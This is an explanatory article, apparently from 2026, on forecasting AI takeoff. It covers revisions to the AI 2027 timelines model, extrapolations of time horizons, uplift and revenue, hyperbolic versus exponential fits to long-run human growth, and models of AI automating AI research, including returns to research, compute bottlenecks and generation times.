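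Two contributors to the scenario had cited new METR results as support for that curve. The AI Futures Project apologized for the error but noted that the graph showed higher horizons in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the comparison had understated the group's case. It also acknowledged that the new results were mostly evidence about the current doubling time and gave little indication of whether doublings were getting shorter.

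Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced the forecast with the model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is less demanding than a superhuman coder because the AI does not have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous.

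In the new model, the horizon depends on effective compute instead of calendar time. The first doubling takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as many as the one before. The old rule corresponds to d = 0.9, and d = 1 gives an exponential. Computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years, so a doubling can take longer even if it requires a smaller increase in effective compute.

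Lifland set d by estimating how hard various jumps in task length are, without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93, while comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 0.7. These estimates imply a trend that stays close to exponential at first and bends sharply once tasks last weeks or months. A formula with a constant d cannot have that shape, but he kept it for its simplicity and chose a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

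Under the new model, with Lifland's median parameters, a superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, five years later than in the old superexponential case. About two years of the delay come from a smaller speed-up before full automation. In the old model, AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of progress indefinitely, even though further improvements become harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds another year, as does the need for computing power to run experiments. New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons, add only about a year.

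In AI 2027, once AI had taken over AI research, each doubling of the resulting research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The new model attributes most of any such acceleration to research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the median case, better taste alone makes each doubling take 20% longer than the last, but doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. Takeoff can still be fast because computing power keeps growing, and 26% of simulations go from automated coder to superintelligence within a year.

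The date of the automated coder remains very sensitive to d. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, found that assuming exponential growth moved his median from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if horizons were doubling every four months. A user of the model's website who set d to 1 got 2042, and another who set it to 0.99 got January 2040. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing d alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

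These shifts are larger than in the earlier table partly because Lifland had raised his threshold to roughly 125 years of work. Reaching a high threshold takes many doublings, and if they do not get easier, the last of them fall in years when computing power grows slowly. Kokotajlo thought Lifland's threshold was far too high and used a lower one, so his dates moved less.

### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

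By the summer of 2026, the forecasters considered their dependence on time horizons a serious weakness. They disagreed about both d and the threshold, and METR was running out of tasks long enough to test new models. Their August update therefore added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive.

The forecasters' preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest extrapolation assumes that the gain, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

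With so few doublings, the choice of curve matters much less. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall only from 21 months to 18. On the time-horizon scale, the same change cut the wait from 73 months to 37.

The main uncertainty is now the current level of uplift. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, a current uplift of 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months, and 4 gives 13 months. Better surveys and experiments could narrow that range, whereas no experiment available today can measure the difficulty of a 100-year task.

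The other new method extrapolates revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters had to guess how much a leading company would be earning when it achieved an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from horizons, uplift and revenue. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a separate comparison, the group judged that AI had progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

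### What the dispute showed about the curve

The forecast dates turned out to be a poor test of the curve. In August 2026, Lifland told Filan that he now gave superexponential growth a 90% chance, twice his original figure, even though his model predicted later dates than before. The dates had moved mainly because of the speed-up and the supply of computing power. The arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2035 would therefore not show whether the 10% rule is right.

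A more direct test is whether doubling times shrink as the rule requires. After t months, the next doubling should take T0 − a·t, so a 4.5-month doubling time should shrink by a month every ten months. From April 2025 to November 2026, the rule without any speed-up implies an average doubling time of 3.6 months, the same as METR's November estimate for recent models. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months would match that estimate equally well, but under the rule the next doubling should take only about two and a half months. By January 2029, the rule gives an infinite horizon, while constant doublings give a horizon about 135 times as long as in November 2026.

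The mechanism behind the curve has some support. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that 50% horizons are already growing superexponentially on software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes on those tasks, so extra length is less of an obstacle. On many other tasks, poor judgment still holds it back. This makes an upward bend more plausible for easily checked software work, but does not show when a broader trend would bend or by how much.

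Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past and put the singularity in 2045 with equal justification. Lifland replied that forecasters would have to rely on intuition until they agreed on a better trend to extrapolate. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, changing the cut in each successive doubling time from 10% to about 2% moves the singularity from January 2029 to 2045. After one year, the horizons on those two curves differ by less than a fifth, which is far too little to detect with METR's measurements.

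## Hyperbolic and exponential fits to the long run of human growth

METR's data cover only a few years, so some forecasters look for evidence of accelerating growth in a much longer record. World population and economic output have grown faster and faster over thousands of years. If that growth has followed a hyperbola, a fast AI takeoff would continue an old pattern. But a series of exponentials also fits this history and has different implications for the future.

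### The population hyperbola of 1960

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They fitted it to 24 estimates that ran from the time of Christ to 1958:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This curve is a hyperbola with an exponent of almost exactly 1, and it goes to infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Its typical error was about 7%. The usual model of animal populations is a logistic curve, in which crowding slows growth, but von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster.

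They chose the exact day at least partly as a joke, but the formula gave a testable forecast. World population was still finite in December 2026, after the date had passed. The table compares the formula's forecasts with actual population, in billions. The actual figures come from Kremer's data up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
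| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The forecast began to fail long before population fell below the curve. David Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. If growth had stayed hyperbolic, the rate would have kept rising. But population was already above the curve in 1968 and stayed there for another quarter of a century. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". To tell whether a trend is still hyperbolic, forecasters should therefore check whether doubling times are still shrinking, not just whether the latest value is near the curve.

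Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because the world ran out of room. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) reports that annual births peaked at 146 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132 million by 2025, and that the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

### Kremer's explanation of the hyperbola

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained why population might grow hyperbolically. More people produce more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. With the amount of land fixed, output in his simplest model is

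output = A·p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Population rises until income per person falls to the level at which population stops growing. That makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two thirds, doubling A allows eight times as many people.

Each person is equally likely to invent something, whatever the size of the population, and everyone can use the result. Technology therefore grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two steps gives

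growth rate of population = g·p/(1 − α)

A growth rate proportional to size produces a hyperbola with an exponent of 1. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that each extra billion people added about half a percentage point to the annual growth rate. Extrapolating that relationship from the 1990 population gives a singularity around the end of 2025, close to the date predicted in 1960.

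Kremer also found evidence for the mechanism without fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, and they had. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. The four surviving regions would fall in that order by chance 1 time in 24. The model fits the sizes of the gaps less well. To match the Old World's population density in 1500, it needs an effect of population on growth about six times as large as the one Kremer estimated from world data.

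His fuller model predicts the slowdown too. Once technology advances faster than population can grow, incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. More output then no longer leads to more people, which breaks the feedback loop.

### Hanson's sequence of exponentials

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits a sum of exponentials to estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson calls each exponential a growth mode. The fastest mode is too small to notice at first but eventually dominates the total.

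Four exponentials fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The exponentials had more adjustable parameters, which BIC penalizes, but the difference in error would easily outweigh that penalty if the errors were independent. They are not independent, because actual output drifts above and below the fitted curve for centuries at a time.

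One of the four modes had no obvious historical meaning and seemed only to smooth the transition to industry. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three modes and an adjustable sharpness for each transition:

| Mode | Doubling time, four modes | Doubling time, three modes | Largest from (three modes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC |
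| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the three-mode version, each mode grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a fourth mode followed the same pattern, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-mode version gives a doubling time for the next mode of between about two and a half weeks and four years. Based on how much the economy grew in earlier modes, the four-mode version gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162 as possible dates for the transition, while the three-mode version gives 1976 or 1996. These estimates are based on three or four past modes, one of which is the evolution of animal brains.

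Hanson's preferred curve has no singularity, but it has also predicted too much growth, because it does not capture the slowdown that ended the population hyperbola. It implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years in 2020, halfway through the transition to industry, but by Roodman's figures world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The World Bank's *GEP June 2025 Foreword* (2025) expected growth to average 2.5% in the 2020s, the slowest decade since the 1960s. At that rate, output doubles every 28 years.

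### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

A single smooth curve leaves no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. In a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks that affect all later growth. In simplified form, his equation for world output Y is

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Here, s sets the pace, δ is mainly depreciation, and B describes how growth depends on the economy's size. Without the last two terms, growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is positive, with an exponent of 1/B.

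Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is B = 0.55, which means each doubling of output takes about 32% less time than the last. This is a much sharper acceleration than the 10% reduction in AI 2027. The fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for the singularity, when output becomes infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either way and a negligible chance that it never happens. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make the singularity possible but not inevitable.

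The date depends on which data he uses:

| Data | Median date of singularity |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 2047 |
| Same, with early output adjusted up or down | 2043 or 2050 |
| Same, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| World output since 1 million BC | 2041 or 2060, depending on the spacing of recent data |
| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

Adding data from 2000 to 2019 pushed the projected date 16 years later, almost as long as the period added. The range of 16 years either way assumes that the equation is right, so it does not account for the possibility that growth has stopped accelerating.

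Roodman tested the equation by fitting it only to data before a given date and checking where the next value fell among the fitted model's simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the values would be spread evenly across the percentiles of those outcomes. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th percentile, while the four since 1990 were low. The model predicted too little growth during the industrial revolution and too much in recent decades. On a smooth path to a singularity in 2047, output would have grown by about 8% in 2025, but the World Bank's estimate in *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* was 2.7%.

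Roodman acknowledges these failures but does not think they show that steady growth is permanent. He argues that acceleration is easier to explain in standard economic theory than constant growth, which economists usually get by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate.

### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel challenged the hyperbolic account in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the ancient data are too unreliable to establish a smooth acceleration, and that one or two jumps in growth could look like hyperbolic growth.

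The data are weak. Roodman uses error margins of 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. Before 1500, he has to fill in most figures for income per person by assuming that income rose with population. The prehistoric estimates are worse. Hanson replaced one set with a newer figure of half a million people, but Roodman found that the inhabited area and population density given in the source of that figure multiply to nearly 10 million.

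In Kremer's population table, a jump in the growth rate can easily look like steady acceleration. He points out that growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600. But the first period includes several thousand years of very slow growth before farming was widespread. From 4000 BC to the year 1, growth averaged 0.080% a year, slightly faster than in the following 16 centuries. Population grew about 60-fold between 4000 BC and 1500. The hyperbola predicts that the growth rate also rose 60-fold over that period, but the table shows no clear lasting rise. Population doubled about every 930 years on average, very close to the doubling time of Hanson's farming mode.

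This pattern supports Garfinkel's second objection, but his first objection makes it weaker evidence. According to Kremer, the people who compiled these estimates seem to have assumed that population jumped after major inventions and then leveled off. Some of the jumps may therefore come from that assumption.

Kremer answers part of the data objection by noting that random errors should hide the relationship he found. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth over the next period looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Roodman's adjustments to early output also moved his singularity date by only a few years. Neither point shows that growth rose smoothly between the main economic revolutions.

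In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that it had mainly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to size (B = 1). Any positive B produces a singularity, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule one out. He is right about the equation, but this does not answer the objection about jumps, because a single curve fitted to a history with two large upward jumps would also give a positive B. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair.

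### What another acceleration would look like

Growth rates have risen enormously in the past, so the steady growth of the past century is weak evidence that they cannot rise again. AI might raise them by restoring a feedback loop that Open Philanthropy says broke around 1880, when higher output stopped leading to more people. If AI could do the work of researchers, higher output could pay for more computers to do research, even if the human population shrank. The historical data cannot show how strong this effect would be.

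The two kinds of curve imply very different transitions. On Roodman's hyperbola, annual growth would take about 12 years to rise from 10% to 30%. In Hanson's account, a new sector that doubled every two weeks would grow from a thousandth the size of the existing economy to the same size in 20 weeks.

By Christiano's definition, Roodman's hyperbola gives a slow takeoff, as does the simpler hyperbola described earlier. Hanson's two-week mode would give a fast takeoff without a singularity, because output would double within a year before a separate four-year doubling could finish.

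The two fits also differ in when the acceleration would come and how it would end. Roodman's equation ties the date to the size of the economy, apart from random shocks, while Hanson can only guess from a few past intervals. In an exponential mode, growth settles at a new constant rate and stays there unless another mode takes over. Hyperbolic growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it. Roodman suggests that delays in adopting inventions, changes in people's behavior or limits on natural resources could stop it. When he added resource depletion to a simulated economy, output shot up and then collapsed.

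## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters can also derive a growth curve from an assumed mechanism instead of fitting one to past data. In the usual models of this kind, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The forecaster chooses an equation for each step and solves for the curve. The choice of equations can determine in advance whether the curve contains a singularity.

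### From research labor to a growth curve

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The parameter β is positive and again reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only 52%. Technology can keep growing exponentially only if the number of researchers does too, which economists call semi-endogenous growth. Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation with research compute in place of L.

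In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency and AI systems do all the research. A company with compute C can run a number of AI researchers proportional to C·A, so L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this becomes dA/dt = kA^r, with k = δ·C^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. As in Kremer's population model, better technology supports more researchers, who improve the technology further. Ord points out that the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but no smarter, so it describes an explosion of labor rather than intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

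Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give an example. A company has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months and leaves the company with two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and progress is slowing down. If it needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings occur within eight months.

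The table assumes that the first doubling takes 6 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 121 months | 605 months | never |
| 1 | the same | 60 months | 120 months | never |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 52 months | 88 months | month 176 |
| 1.15 | 10% shorter | 39 months | 53 months | month 61 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 35 months | 43 months | month 46 |

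In *AI 2027*, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.15. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 shortens the time for ten doublings from ten years to three.

### Estimating the returns to research

Most empirical studies estimate a different number, the ratio λ/β, which they often also call r. To keep the two apart, let ρ = λ/β be the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two numbers are related by

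r = 1 + λ·(1 − 1/ρ)

r and ρ cross 1 together, so we can tell from ρ alone whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. Suppose ρ is 2 and the first doubling takes 6 months. If λ is 1, r is 1.5 and the singularity comes after 20 months. If λ is 0.1, r is 1.05 and the singularity comes after almost 15 years.

The simplest way to estimate ρ is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, the conventional model predicts an explosion if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. But the ratio is reliable only if efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for a long time.

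*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research effort with statistical fits of Jones's equation. For Stockfish, a chess program, it used 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and measured research effort by the number of test games the developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4, which pointed to an explosion. The full fit, which is the better method, gave a ρ of only 0.83 (λ = 0.39, β = 0.48), which pointed to a slowdown.

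For four other fields, they had only the overall efficiency gain over a period and a count of the authors publishing on the subject. They used Bayesian estimates, which combine that single observation with a very wide prior.

| Field | Ratio of growth rates | Fitted ρ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
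| Programs for solving logic problems | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Three of the four intervals include 1. All four also depend on the assumptions that the equation is right and that counting authors is a good measure of research effort, and neither can be tested with one observation per field. For productivity in the whole US economy, Erdil and colleagues estimated a ρ of about 0.25 from 67 years of data, but they could not rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect on productivity.

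The US data also show why r is harder to estimate than ρ. Productivity and research effort rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that the 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. If both had grown exactly exponentially, the data would determine only the ratio λ/β. A long, steady trend can therefore help show whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply. *GATE*, for example, uses a ρ of 1.25, based on work by Erdil and colleagues, and assumes a λ of 0.4. Together these give an r of 1.08, but the same ρ with a λ of 1 would give 1.2.

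### Adjusting the estimates for automated research

Historical estimates of ρ come from a period when human researchers had growing amounts of compute. Forecasters have to adjust them, mostly by judgment, to apply them to AI researchers working with fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson put ρ at roughly 1 to 4 on historical evidence, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because compute would no longer grow. They gave a 30% to 60% chance that software progress alone would keep accelerating after full automation.

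Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it in steps. They doubled it because efficiency gains also let a company train more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because some past gains came from methods that worked only at new, larger scales. Finally, they lowered it to a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, to account for returns that worsen as software improves.

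The median is only slightly above 1, and a single adjustment could change that. The doubling for more capable models was a compromise between a factor of 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would make the final median almost exactly 1, while using 2.5 would make it 1.5. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also reports estimates above and below 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and describes the measures behind them as very imperfect.

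The range for ρ looks less extreme when converted to r. With the median value of 0.3 for the exponent on labor, it corresponds to r between 0.55 and 1.22. Even so, if the first doubling took 6 months, ten doublings would take almost 30 years with r at 0.55 and less than three years with r at 1.22.

### How labor and compute combine

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers. Davidson and Houlden combine the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

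research input = L^α · C^(1−α)

They set α to 0.5, so with fixed compute, each 100-fold increase in labor raises the research input tenfold. More labor always helps, however little compute there is per researcher. The exponent on labor in the growth equation falls from λ to λα, so r becomes 1 + λα − β. At their median values (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), r is 1.05.

A more general formula allows compute to become a hard bottleneck:

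research input = (½·L^s + ½·C^s)^(1/s)

The value of s determines how easily labor can replace compute. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − s). As s approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If s is negative and compute is fixed, adding labor can raise the research input only up to a limit. The table shows how much the research input grows when labor increases and compute stays fixed, with both starting at 1.

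| Increase in labor | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 900-fold | 30 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 16 | 2 |

The 900-fold row matches Davidson and Houlden's assumed starting point, where 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person replace each human researcher. Once the research input has nearly reached its ceiling, extra labor no longer matters and r falls to 1 − β, which is always below 1. With β at 0.25, each doubling then takes 19% longer than the last, whereas under Cobb-Douglas each doubling is 3% shorter than the last.

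Past data are little help in choosing between these formulas. If labor and compute grow in step, they all give the same research input. In recent years, compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers, which is the reverse of what automation would cause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measuring the returns to research when growth is not steady and balanced as future work.

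Surveys offer a little evidence. The researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%. The Cobb-Douglas formula with median values implies 50%, which is fairly close. But many formulas that give similar results for a tenfold change give completely different results for a million-fold one.

Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. However, if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models, more efficient training helps little, because companies will use the freed compute to make those models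 larger, and the experiments will have to grow with them. How far compute limits an intelligence explosion therefore depends largely on whether small experiments remain informative as the best models improve.

### More than one feedback loop

Holding hardware fixed isolates the effect of software, but AI could also design better chips, and the income from AI could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to a network of research fields in which progress in one raises productivity in the others. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Both effects can help offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

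In a version of the model with two fields, AI does all the research on both software and chips, and the amount of AI labor is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If λ is the same in both fields, growth accelerates when the two values of ρ add up to more than 1. For example, software growth with a ρ of 0.7 would slow down by itself, but it would accelerate when combined with chip growth with a ρ of 0.5.

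Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though these may be too high because they include gains that came from manufacturing experience rather than research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, chip technology 65% and chip production 80%. But the loops with the best odds involve factories and equipment, so they probably take the longest to complete. The equation dA/dt = kA^r does not include this kind of delay.

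### Superexponential growth without a singularity

As noted earlier, the power law A^r gives every superexponential path a singularity, while A·log(A) does not. (For r above 1, the hyperbola's exponent is 1/(r − 1).) To find the general condition for a singularity, Ord replaces the power law with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up those times gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

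t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A0 to infinity

The model has a singularity if f(A) stays positive and this integral is finite. For f(A) = A·log(A), the integral grows extremely slowly, like log(log(A)), but without limit, so A never becomes infinite. The table compares several functions.

| dA/dt is proportional to | Growth of A | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| √A | like t² | no |
| A | exponential | no |
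| A·log(A) | double-exponential | no |
| A·(log A)² | faster than any hyperbola | yes |
| A^1.2 | hyperbola with exponent 5 | yes |
| e^A | slower than any hyperbola until the final moment | yes |

Only a narrow band of functions gives superexponential growth without a singularity. Ord suggests that AI progress could fall within this band if AI researchers share ideas. If there are A researchers and sharing makes each one's productivity proportional to log(A), progress is proportional to A·log(A). But he accepts that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of the band. On its own, this argument would be a minor correction to the standard model.

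### Generation time

His stronger argument concerns the generation time, his term for how long one cycle of an AI system helping to build its successor takes. In models based on differential equations, every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can contribute.

If A starts at 1 and dA/dt = A², with time measured in years, A grows to infinity in one year. If improvements instead arrive only once a year, each adding A² to the previous level, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on. This growth is still very fast, roughly double-exponential, but A is only 2 after one year.

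A fixed generation time rules out a singularity, because only a finite number of generations can finish before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum and A to grow without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, since their sum is infinite. If each generation takes half as long as the previous one, as in Solomonoff's example, the sum is finite, and even adding 1 to A in every generation produces a singularity.

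Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough. In the sequence above, doubling times fall towards zero while every generation still takes a year.

Eth and Davidson considered this obstacle for training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs can finish within 20 months. To shorten the runs, a company has to use some of its efficiency gains for speed instead of for a more powerful model. A 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for the model. They concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and their results hardly changed.

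Ord argues that such savings must end somewhere, because every kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time. Suppose each generation doubles A, the first takes 6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, the singularity comes at month 60. A minimum of one month prevents the singularity, and generation times stop shrinking around month 50. By month 60, A has still doubled 27 times and is growing about 4,000-fold a year.

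### Phases of an explosion

Ord therefore expects an explosion to follow different curves at different times, in four phases that he numbers from 0 to 3:

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Humans do the research | Exponential |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall | Superexponential |
| 2 | AI does all the work, with generation times near their minimum | Exponential, but much faster |
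| 3 | Progress approaches a ceiling | Logistic |

The available chips, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data on some subjects could set the ceiling below the limit of intelligence itself. Growth in phase 2 is exponential because this sequence assumes that each generation improves A by a constant factor.

A hyperbola could fit data from phase 1 very well and still give the wrong singularity date, because the process that shortens the doubling times ends with phase 1. The length of the takeoff would depend mostly on the minimum generation time, which is hard to estimate from phase 1 data.

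### What a measurement of r can establish

Ord concludes from these results that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we assume a particular equation, because whether a singularity occurs depends on the values of f(A) as A grows to infinity. He still counts an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as some evidence against it.

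A numerical comparison supports this. Suppose that a company has 148 AI researchers, a number whose natural logarithm is 5. At that point, A·log(A) rises with A at the same proportional rate as A^1.2, so a perfect measurement would give r = 1.2 for both. If the first doubling takes 6 months in both cases, they continue as follows:

| Doublings | Power law, r = 1.2 | A·log(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 months | 16.1 months |
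| 5 | 23 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 35 months | 40 months |
| 20 | 43 months | 61 months |
| Infinitely many | 46 months | never |

After three doublings, the curves are nine days apart, a gap that no existing measure of AI progress could detect. When the power law goes to infinity, the other curve has doubled between 12 and 13 times.

An r below 1 is no more conclusive, because it could rise later if AI also began to improve chips or if a new method made research easier. And r is hard to measure even when the equation is known. After a first doubling of 6 months, the second takes another 6 months if r is 1, and only about six days less if r is 1.05.

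However, most questions about takeoff concern a limited number of doublings. In the table, the two curves reach ten doublings within six months of each other, while with an r of 0.8 ten doublings would take ten years. A good measurement of r would therefore help forecast the next few doublings, even though it could not show whether the curve has a singularity.

### Fast progress without acceleration

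Growth can be dangerous without accelerating. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then provides no further speed-up. If progress with human researchers would have followed A(t), it now follows A(10t), so each year brings a decade of progress. The curve keeps its shape, but companies and governments have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

Over any practical period, this speed-up matters more than a moderately high r. If efficiency doubles every 6 months with human researchers, ten doublings take 6 months after a tenfold speed-up, but 35 months on a curve that starts at the old pace with r = 1.2. The r = 1.2 curve overtakes the faster exponential only in the last hour before its singularity.

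Most of the acceleration in Davidson and Houlden's median case also comes from the initial speed-up. They assume that software had been doubling every three months and that full automation makes this eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11 days. Their ρ starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero as software approaches its ceiling. Running their equations with these median values gives doubling times that shrink only to about 10 days before they start to lengthen. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with 32 times if the eightfold speed-up had stayed constant.

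Across all their simulations, they put the chance of fitting more than three years of overall AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. The first outcome needs little or no acceleration after automation, while the second needs a large initial speed-up or returns that stay high for many doublings.

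## What the speed-up measured in 2026 implies

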